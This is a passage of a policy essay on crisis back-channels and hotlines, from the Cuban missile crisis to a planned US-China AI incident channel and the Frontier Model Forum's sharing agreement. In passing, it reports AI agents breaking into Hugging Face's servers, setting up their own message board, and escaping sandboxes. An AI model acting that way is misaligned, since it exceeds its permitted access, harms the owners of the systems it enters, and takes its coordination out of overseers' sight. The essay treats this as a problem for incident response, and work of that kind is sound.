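On the evening of 27 October, after an American reconnaissance plane was shot down over Cuba, Robert Kennedy asked Dobrynin to meet him alone. The president had just sent Khrushchev a formal letter offering not to invade Cuba if the missiles left, and his brother was to add what the letter left out. Dobrynin's *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962) records Kennedy saying that the generals were pressing the president to return fire and that events could get out of control. When Dobrynin asked about the American missiles in Turkey, Kennedy said the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. They could leave in four or five months, but the president could say nothing about it publicly, because a one-sided announcement would tear NATO apart. Kennedy asked for an answer the next day and gave Dobrynin a direct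 telephone number at the White House.

Soviet leaders had better reasons to believe this message than the earlier ones. It came from the president's brother and agreed with a formal letter sent the same day. They could also see American forces preparing to attack, and within five months they would know whether the missiles had left Turkey.

The promise also gave each side leverage over the other. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, later wrote that the Americans would have considered their assurance void if Moscow had mentioned it. Moscow could embarrass the Kennedys by publishing the deal if they broke it. Khrushchev tried to put the understanding in a letter, but Robert Kennedy handed it back on 30 October. He told Dobrynin that such a document could ruin his political career if it came out (*Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, 1962). He offered his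 word instead, pointed to the promise the president had kept about Thailand, and named two officials who would confirm the understanding. Dobrynin took the letter back before he had instructions from Moscow, judging that refusing to do so would only weaken what Kennedy had said. In doing so, he gave up the best evidence his government would have had. The United States removed the missiles the following spring.

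American officials denied for decades that this had been a trade. The American Interest still calls it "not quite the same" and adds that Khrushchev had decided to give in before Dobrynin's cable arrived. That timing limits how much credit the offer deserves, though the cable does seem to have made Moscow act faster. The denial of a trade is less convincing. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has collected participants' accounts, including the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen's 1989 admission that when he edited Robert Kennedy's diary into the book *Thirteen Days*, he removed a passage that explicitly treated Turkey as part of the deal.

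By Bundy's count, nine people in Washington knew about the trade, more than the number Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin, and none of them leaked it. But keeping the secret required lying. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, the president told former presidents Eisenhower and Truman that he had rejected the trade. For the next quarter of a century, anyone who studied the crisis to learn how to handle another one relied on a record that omitted an important concession.

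### Kissinger, Dobrynin and the uninformed delegation

Nine years later Dobrynin was still ambassador and had another private channel to the White House, this time through Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser. The two governments have since published their records of it. *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador* (Burr, 2007) introduces these records and describes how the two men kept Secretary of State William Rogers uninformed.

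The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, with Gerard Smith leading the American delegation and Vladimir Semenov the Soviet one. Moscow wanted to limit only anti-ballistic missile systems (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. Washington also wanted to stop the Soviet build-up of offensive missiles. On 9 January 1971, Kissinger secretly offered Dobrynin an ABM agreement in return for a freeze on new intercontinental missiles while talks on a fuller limit continued. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* uses Nixon's secret tapes to show why he and Kissinger kept this from Smith, Rogers and the defence secretary. They feared leaks and thought their own officials would settle for too little, and Nixon wanted the credit.

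In May the two channels interfered with each other. Over dinner and then during a long boat trip, Semenov talked to Smith about linking an ABM agreement to a freeze. Smith had never heard of the idea and took it for a new Soviet offer. On 11 May Kissinger rang Dobrynin to complain that "our channel is not working properly", according to the transcript in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Smith wanted to reply to Semenov, and Kissinger could not tell him to ignore what he had heard, because Kissinger's talks with Dobrynin were secret. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to propose anything and that Semenov had denied doing so. Kissinger suspected that the Soviets were trying to play one channel against the other. But the cause may just have been confusion, since Dobrynin also said that the Soviet delegation knew nothing of the private talks.

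Kissinger finally told Smith over breakfast on 19 May, the day before the public announcement. Smith saw at once that the drafting was loose. The text had the two countries agreeing to agree, and it weakened the American position by assuming there would be an ABM agreement. Kissinger accepted one suggestion and said he had no room for further changes. Smith recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that he had refused to take any responsibility for the wording.

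The looseness soon caused trouble. Kissinger had asked for the word "simultaneously" in the Soviet letter, so that the two agreements would have to be reached together, but he settled for Dobrynin's assurance that the letter already implied it. Within days the Soviet delegation said it would discuss the freeze only after the two sides had fully negotiated the ABM agreement. The deal also left open which offensive weapons the freeze would cover. When the White House later needed advice on limiting missile submarines, Smith ended his reply by saying that in the time allowed "this is best I can suggest". State Department historians say the messages between Smith and Kissinger often show miscommunication or outright misunderstanding.

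The channel did break a deadlock that had lasted more than a year, and the two countries signed both agreements in Moscow in May 1972. Smith said he cared about the product, not the process, and he thought the product was good. But he could have read the text without joining the secret talks. Rogers likewise told Nixon's chief of staff that he didn't need to take part but "I do have to be informed". In an AI incident, a president's envoy might agree with Beijing to shut down a model without knowing that copies of it were running elsewhere, a mistake that could be prevented by letting one engineer read the draft.

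### Three kinds of contact between scientists

Scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Participants in the Pugwash conferences that followed attended as individuals, though Soviet scientists needed their government's permission. They mostly shared arguments, such as how instruments could detect a secret nuclear test and why missile defences might lead the other side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders rejected the argument about missile defences in 1967 but signed a treaty based on it in 1972. Pugwash probably helped persuade them, but American officials had also been making the same case to them directly.

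Pugwash also produced a back-channel in 1967, when two French participants carried messages to North Vietnam for the American government. Their contact was Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. The effort failed to start peace talks.

In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up earthquake-measuring stations near both countries' nuclear test sites. The American government was not a party to the agreement. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the academy who also advised the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made the project possible. By July American scientists were recording ground movements near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during the tests. Even so, the project weakened the old American objection that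 the Soviet Union would never let foreigners monitor its tests on site. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's sites in a joint experiment.

The laboratory-to-laboratory programme of the 1990s had the most tangible results. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the heads of American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories visited each other in February 1992, with their governments' approval. Their staff began with joint physics experiments. From 1994, with US Department of Energy funding, the American laboratories also helped Russian institutes guard and keep count of their plutonium and enriched uranium. They shared ways of protecting the material but did not share weapon designs. The programme gave the institutes detectors, locks and better inventories, largely because the scientists who took part worked there and could get the equipment installed.

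Most unofficial talks on AI resemble Pugwash more than the laboratory programme. AI companies could copy the laboratories by exchanging methods for guarding model weights or stopping runaway agents, without revealing how they train their models.

### Unofficial talks on AI

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run the longest of the US-China dialogues on military AI described here. According to Brookings's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the two teams met quietly in neutral countries for five years, funded by two private foundations, and held their ninth meeting in Munich in February 2024. They agreed that AI weapons should obey the laws of war and operate under suitable human control, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

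They also started a glossary. For the first six terms, which include "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", they set the two governments' published definitions side by side instead of writing shared ones. This could help prevent misunderstandings in an emergency. If an American official asked whether a system was "autonomous", a Chinese counterpart using a narrower definition might truthfully say no and leave a false impression.

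The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts, some of them from Tsinghua, at separate meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged the meetings with the knowledge of American, British and Chinese officials. Company employees are closer to the systems than most think-tank experts, but policy staff would not be the ones to shut down a server.

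The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists called for "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. Like the early Pugwash statements, their statement carries some weight because of the signatories' standing, but nobody has to comply with it.

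The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) took part in less formal talks in 2026. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe their six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April. Kelly works for IST, and the other two came from different organisations. They spoke at two public forums about the risk of people losing control of advanced AI, and Kelly presented a method, borrowed from intelligence work, for spotting the warning signs. They found the side meetings with researchers, officials and people from industry more substantial than the formal sessions. They were private citizens, but Kelly had served twice on the National Security Council staff and Beall had directed AI strategy at a Pentagon centre, so they knew whom to brief when they got home.

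### Do such talks change policy?

The organisers believe that the unofficial talks influence official diplomacy. Brookings says it kept the talks discreet partly to help the American and Chinese governments gain the confidence to talk directly. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed an official AI dialogue in November 2023, after about four years of these unofficial meetings. A year later they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which the two teams in the unofficial talks had agreed earlier.

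The order of events fits the claim but doesn't prove it. The American government had already committed to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022, so the talks can't have been the source of the American policy. American officials may have learned from the talks that China would accept it too, which would have been useful. The case for the 2026 trip is weaker. Kelly and colleagues describe their work as preparation for serious dialogue, but they also report that, while they were still in China, a newspaper confirmed that AI would be on the agenda when Presidents Trump and Xi met in May. The trip may have helped people prepare for that discussion, but it probably didn't cause it.

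Unofficial talks also failed to keep the official ones going. The Chinese and American governments held one AI meeting in May 2024 and had not held another by September 2026, though they had agreed that May to try again. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) says that experts already discuss many of the technical questions and that the main obstacles are political. Xiao has a stake in such talks, as deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that works with Brookings, but openly acknowledges their limits. Xiao also says that researchers from the two countries have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that some worry that taking part could make later travel harder or cause trouble for their employers.

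Participants in Track 2 talks can explore ideas that an official would have to reject, because they can't commit their governments. This lack of authority is also the usual objection to the talks, but it matters less if someone in power is listening, as Gorbachev was to Velikhov. Chinese participants from state-backed institutions may have closer links to their government than their American counterparts do. Those links make them more useful as messengers, but also make it harder for an American to know whether a remark is a personal opinion or an official hint. Washington misread Feklisov in this way.

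The lack of authority is a much more serious problem during an incident. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI while governments have the power to manage a national crisis. A scientist in Beijing who had met an American counterpart in Geneva might be able to tell her within an hour that an attack looked like a test that had escaped rather than a state attack. She would have reason to listen, especially if he sent server names she could check. But he might need permission to send them, and she would still have to persuade her own government to believe a foreigner its officials had never met.

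## Hotlines, and why calls went unanswered

A message on an official hotline comes from someone authorized to speak for a government, so the recipient doesn't have to guess whether it is official, as Washington did with its lunchtime messenger in 1962. But the office that receives a warning also has to pass it to people who can act on it, and they have to believe it. Governments have failed at these steps, sometimes on purpose.

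### Text, tests and translators

Official messages were slow in 1962 too. When Dobrynin wanted to cable Moscow from the Soviet embassy, a telegraph runner collected the message. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) repeats Dobrynin's recollection that the embassy could only pray the runner would go straight to the Western Union office and not stop to chat with a girl.

The two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to set up a faster link. It used teleprinters, which send and print typed text, rather than the red telephone of legend. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Washington typed in English and Moscow in Russian, and translators worked at the receiving end. Because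 the messages were written, a leader could reread them and take advice before answering, and both capitals had the same text to refer to.

Staff were on duty day and night and tested the link every hour, often by sending passages from literature, so a break could go unnoticed for an hour at most. A line tested once a year could be broken for months before anyone noticed.

The Moscow–Washington hotline was first used in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Premier Alexei Kosygin sent President Lyndon Johnson a message after war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later recalled learning that morning that nobody had connected the American terminal, which was in the Pentagon, to the White House. If he remembered correctly, hourly tests had checked the cable for nearly four years without covering the last two miles from the Pentagon to the president.

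The leaders exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying towards the scene only to investigate. Soviet forces might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. On 10 June Kosygin threatened military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson replied that Israel was about to stop, and moved American warships closer to Syria. The fighting ended that day, but Israel had by then taken the ground it wanted, so it's hard to say what the messages contributed. Ruhl says the effect of any hotline is hard to judge, because most of the exchanges are classified and nobody can rerun a crisis without the line.

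In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to use their hotline to report accidents with nuclear weapons and to give notice of some missile launches. After that, the officers on duty had a better idea of what the line was for.

### Where the chain broke

The failures happened at different points:

| Step | Case | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passing a notice on | Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Norway warned Moscow, but the warning did not reach the radar crews |
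| Answering | Aircraft collision, 2001 | American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials |
| Answering | Chinese balloon, 2023 | China's defence ministry refused a call |
| Setting up the channel | US-Russian missile-warning centre | Two presidents signed the agreement, but the centre never opened |

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but nobody told the crews of Russia's warning radars, who saw something resembling a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the incident was, and some think later accounts exaggerate the danger. A faster line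 from Oslo to Moscow would not have helped, because the notice had already arrived. OpenAI's early warnings about its agents stalled inside the company in much the same way.

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, killing the fighter's pilot. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island, and China held its crew of 24 for eleven days. For hours, American diplomats in Beijing could not get a senior Chinese official to talk to them, even though the two capitals had had a hotline since 1998. The Chinese officials may have been waiting for instructions.

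On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Soon afterwards, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The two defence ministries had had a direct telephone link since 2008, but China's ministry declined the call and later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for one. Better training might have helped the officials of 2001, but it would not have changed China's decision to refuse the call in 2023.

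The missile-warning centre might have calmed an alarm like the one in 1995. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in 1998 to share data on missile launches. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum for a centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would work side by side. The governments then argued about taxes and liability for accidents, while relations worsened over American missile defences. Yet the idea was workable, as Russian officers had already sat with Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado over the New Year of 2000, when both governments worried that computers would misread the date. Legal disputes could not delay that centre because it had to be ready by a fixed date.

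### Two messages that got through

In October 2020 American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack before the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called General Li Zuocheng, his Chinese counterpart. He allegedly told Li, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Ruhl cites the call as a reported success for the 2008 link. The two generals spoke again on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol.

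*Peril*, a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, revealed the calls that September. Donald Trump said that Milley had committed treason if the story was true. Some senators wanted him dismissed, and Christopher Miller, the acting defence secretary at the time of the second call, said he had not authorised it. Milley told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had coordinated both calls with the defence secretaries' staffs, and that eight people had sat in on the first and eleven on the second. He was defending himself, but a false account would have been risky with so many witnesses. It is harder to dismiss the objection that he promised a rival advance notice of an attack, which only the president can decide to give.

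The calls may have stopped China from preparing for a US attack, but they can't have averted one, because none was coming. They were also slow for a hotline. According to Milley, China asked for the second call on 31 December and got it eight days later. An eight-day wait is short enough to calm a lasting suspicion but far too long when an AI agent is breaking into computers. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers for only about two days.

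The other message was a warning to a suspected attacker. In 2013 the United States and Russia had agreed to use the link between their nuclear risk reduction centres for cyber incidents as well. On 31 October 2016, according to American press reports, the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering further in the presidential election. The link delivered the message, but its effect is unclear. Officials said afterwards that they had seen no attack on the vote count, but Obama had already warned Putin in person in September, and nobody outside Moscow knows whether Russia had planned one. Emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman kept appearing online until the eve of the vote.

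### Why a state may refuse a call

A government that has not yet decided what to say has good reason not to pick up. Chinese officers answer to the Communist Party's leaders and can't improvise a national position. An early apology or denial might also be impossible to take back. Refusing a call is also a low-risk way to signal anger. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained in 2021 that the line to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room.

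Some Chinese analysts argue that the risk of an accident deters American surveillance, and that a hotline would weaken this deterrent by making accidents less dangerous. Suppose a good line halves the expected harm from each collision between American and Chinese aircraft. If the United States then flies twice as many surveillance missions near China, the total expected harm is unchanged, but China is under twice as much surveillance.

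The same reasoning could apply to AI. If China always helped to contain runaway American agents, American companies might worry less about letting them run away. In a post before the September 2026 talks, China Central Television demanded that Washington first show that any rules bind its own companies, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The Center, a left-leaning Washington think tank, nevertheless expects China to take an interest. It thinks the Chinese Communist Party worries more about a rushed American model than about China's own, and that nationwide chaos caused by a rogue AI could threaten the Party's rule. A government with that fear would want to answer a call about an American model loose on Chinese networks, but it might be less willing to make a call about a Chinese model.

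Ruhl sees China's record of ignoring calls as a reason to invest more in hotlines, so that both sides get into the habit of using them. That habit would help officials who are unsure what to do, but it is less likely to sway leaders who deliberately refuse to answer, unless refusing means losing something they value.

### What regular meetings add

Since 1998 the American and Chinese militaries have had regular talks on safety at sea and in the air under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Officers review recent encounters between their ships and aircraft and discuss how to avoid accidents. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use these talks as the model for a standing body on AI. They conclude that the two governments can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

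The record only partly supports this. The talks were three years old at the time of the Hainan collision, and calls still went unanswered, though the two sides held a special meeting about the collision that September. Chinese and American officers have also spent much of their time in the talks disputing whether the surveillance flights are legal. In August 2022 China cancelled the talks in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. The talks have lasted, but China has been willing to suspend them when relations are bad, which is when an accident would be most dangerous.

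They do give both sides time to settle what nobody can settle during an emergency. Godek and Elmgren want their AI body to do four things:

- agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely share information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- set up procedures for notifying each other of an incident
- consult after an incident and review what happened

The last of these could have caught the 1995 mistake, because the joint reviewers would have asked where Norway's letter went. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing military channels would handle AI weapons in the physical world, so officers who already know each other would deal with a drone that strays in the South China Sea. People who can read system logs would deal with AI agents loose on a company's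 servers.

### The channel that Washington and Beijing announced

Ruhl called for an AI hotline in June 2024, either a new line or an agreement to raise AI incidents on existing ones. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar proposal for an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The proposal left out export controls on chips, the subject most likely to make it fail. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described the two countries as having just held their first AI dialogue, though their governments had also met in May 2024.

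The United States and China reached the agreement at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts. The White House said the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the initials of "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI. China's State Council used nearly the same sentence but wrote "AI incidents". Both governments also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House said the next exchange would be "by November 2026", and the State Council said "in November 2026".

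The texts differ most in what they call the technology. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". But neither the Chinese text nor the announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses it. This is harmless while everyone knows that the two names mean the same thing, but it would matter if an American official later argued that the channel covered only the most advanced systems.

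Separately, China's foreign ministry said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

Bessent gave a few more details of the AI channel in New York on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports him saying that either government could use it to quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models. The wider dialogue would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them. He also wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At that point he was still describing the channel as a future plan.

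Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China's official summary had one line on AI, which called for more communication and coordination, and for keeping AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without saying what they were. On 20 November Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle covers the use of weapons and does nothing to get hotline calls answered.

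As of 5 December 2026, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is open, and there is no public sign that anyone has tested or used it. It may exist in secret, since governments don't publish their hotline numbers. The public evidence shows only an agreement to build a channel, like the 2000 agreement to build the missile-warning centre.

### What remains unsettled

Nobody has said publicly who would answer a call. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on the eve of the Shenzhen meeting that official statements named no staff and did not explain what would happen after an alert. The Treasury led the talks for the United States. It has experience negotiating with China, but it doesn't run a watch room for computer attacks. It also handles trade disputes, which might give Beijing a reason not to answer. An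 operations centre with technical staff on every shift would be better placed to run the line. Any larger joint body may meet resistance in Washington. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

The two governments also haven't said what counts as an incident. The American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, and the Chinese television post called for separating "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". These could conflict over the copying of American models by Chinese companies, which Washington regards as a security matter and Beijing could easily call competition. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a narrow definition and widening it later. Loss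 of control is a promising place to begin, because China's latest AI safety framework, published in September, now lists it as a risk. A short list of examples would help the officer on duty more than a definition. It could include an AI agent attacking systems in the other country, or the theft of a model that is good at hacking.

It is also unclear whether a company could set off an alert. Bessent described one government warning another. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July, OpenAI would have had to tell Washington, Washington would have told Beijing, and Beijing would have had to find the victim. Each handover adds delay and another chance to lose the notice, as Moscow lost Norway's. The channel Bessent described would also work only if the government whose model is responsible knows about the incident. In July neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew at first whose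 agents were involved. Governments would therefore need to use the line to ask questions as well as give warnings. Before the September talks, Reuters reported an American idea that laboratories in both countries should police themselves and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. Neither government's September text mentions companies.

Finally, the recipient has to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose Chinese officials tell American officials that an attack is an accident, and the Americans had thought accident and deliberate attack equally likely. The Chinese officials would certainly say this after a real accident, but they might also say it after 80 per cent of deliberate attacks. The message then raises the probability of an accident only from 50 per cent to 1/(1 + 0.8), or 56 per cent. Now suppose the message includes the agents' server names and a working way to shut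 them off, which the officials would always share after an accident but after only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks. The probability rises to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show why a fact the recipient can check is more convincing than an assurance, even from a senior official. Kosygin's forces could check what he was told by watching the aircraft near the *Liberty*, but Li had to rely on Milley's word.

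The two countries could do some of the groundwork for checking claims before any emergency. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to open the September dialogue with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face breach and to take Chinese questions about it. Engineers who had worked through one real set of logs together would know what to ask for next time. Chinese companies are also publishing more that outsiders can examine. Thorbecke reports that Tencent included independent evaluations of severe risks with its latest model, and that DeepSeek paid an outside group to test whether one of its systems could escape human control. An American official who had read the results of such a test would have some basis for judging a claim that the model had escaped by itself.

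## What AI labs and safety institutes share today

Since March 2025, six American companies have had a channel for communicating about AI threats through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The US and Chinese governments agreed to set up their own channel eighteen months later.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The companies' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what they could tell each other, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Meanwhile, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models.

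The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in frontier models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into the models or tamper with them, and whoever is behind the attempts
- "capabilities of concern", such as skill at hacking, at helping to make weapons of mass destruction, or at acting without human direction

OpenAI's discovery that its agents had set up a message board would seem to fit the third.

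Recipients may use the information for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. A company can try a rival's jailbreak on its own model and train the model to resist it, but can't use what it learns to make a more profitable product. One purpose is incident response, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as writing better response plans in advance. It doesn't mention a duty officer or a deadline for answering a call. The Forum says its legal and technical systems protect the companies' intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law.

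The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had shared safety protocols, security weaknesses and collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It gave no figures, so outsiders can't check how many warnings members sent, how quickly they did so, or whether some members mostly received them. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found it unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used, and it still is. The Forum could publish a yearly count of warnings without revealing secrets.

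The membership had not changed by June 2026, when the Forum's director testified to Congress (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). xAI, also called SpaceXAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia were not on his list. Both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but were not among the Accord's six signatories. Mistral in France and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not in the Forum and have not signed the Accord.

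Hugging Face is also not a member of the Forum, so in July 2026 it could not have shared its list of suspicious servers in the channel, where OpenAI could have read it. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. At first, this would leave out hospitals and web hosts, and one of them may be the victim of the next incident.

### Foreign copiers and accidents at home

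Members have a common interest in stopping others from copying their models through distillation, which relies on sending a model huge numbers of questions. Google and OpenAI published warnings about distillation on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic followed on 23 February. In April, Bloomberg reported that the three had begun using the Forum to share information that helps detect it. Sharing is useful because a copier can spread its questions over several companies' models, and each company then sees only part of the operation.

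Meserole told Congress that a copied model inherits the original's abilities without its safeguards. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The members had already avoided discussing countermeasures because of antitrust worries, so the sharing Bloomberg described was probably cautious.

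I think companies share information more readily about an outside rival than about their own failures. A foreign competitor that copies their work hurts every member and embarrasses none of them, and catching it also holds that competitor back. An accident in a company's own laboratory embarrasses only that company, and the record could end up in a lawsuit. There is no public sign that OpenAI told the other members about its agents' message board in May or June 2026, or that Anthropic had told OpenAI about the sandbox escapes that METR later described.

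The comparison isn't quite fair, because companies like to publicise their complaints about Chinese copiers but wouldn't publicise their own accidents even if they had told each other about them. Jailbreaks are also a partial exception, since Anthropic let the Forum pass on those found in its own models. But the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so admitting to one does a company little harm.

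### Rivals testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's models for dangerous behaviour, using ordinary developer access with some safeguards switched off. They published the results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly by watching how they behaved in invented situations. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users who wanted to do harm, for instance by making drugs or planning an attack. Every model except o3 was sometimes sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear.

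OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered far more often and got more wrong.

In the exercise, each company published some unflattering facts about its own products. The work also gave safety researchers at the two companies a reason to talk, so they might recognise each other's names in an emergency. The exercise survived a commercial dispute. In early August, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, but would still allow access for safety tests. However, the exercise was slow and planned, and the models were already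 on sale. Telling a rival about a fault in an unreleased model would be harder.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to everyone. Through Project Glasswing it gave organisations access to the model so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. OpenAI and Meta were not among the named partners.

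The partners had to use the model for defence. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay. It expected them to share what they learned so that others could benefit, and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

Anthropic chose the recipients itself, without anyone vouching for them. It seems to have picked them the way Manion would pick the parties to an embargo, starting with those who could write or distribute a fix. That explains why Google and Microsoft got a competitor's best model months before the public could use anything like it. It also means a small company with badly protected software had to wait for its suppliers.

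Anthropic could not disclose the flaws the model had found until the owners of the affected systems fixed them, but it wanted to prove that it wasn't making them up. It therefore published hashes of some of its findings. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and nobody can recover the text from it. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the document by the time it published the hash.

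### Two labs and one secret

The biggest test of such secrecy so far began in late 2026. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The news came out in pieces over six days:

| Date | Who spoke | What they made public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 November | Anthropic | A theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers |
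| 2 December | The US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies | AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | The discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's paper |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Both had found weaknesses, in the underlying mathematics, and the post-quantum standards do not share them |

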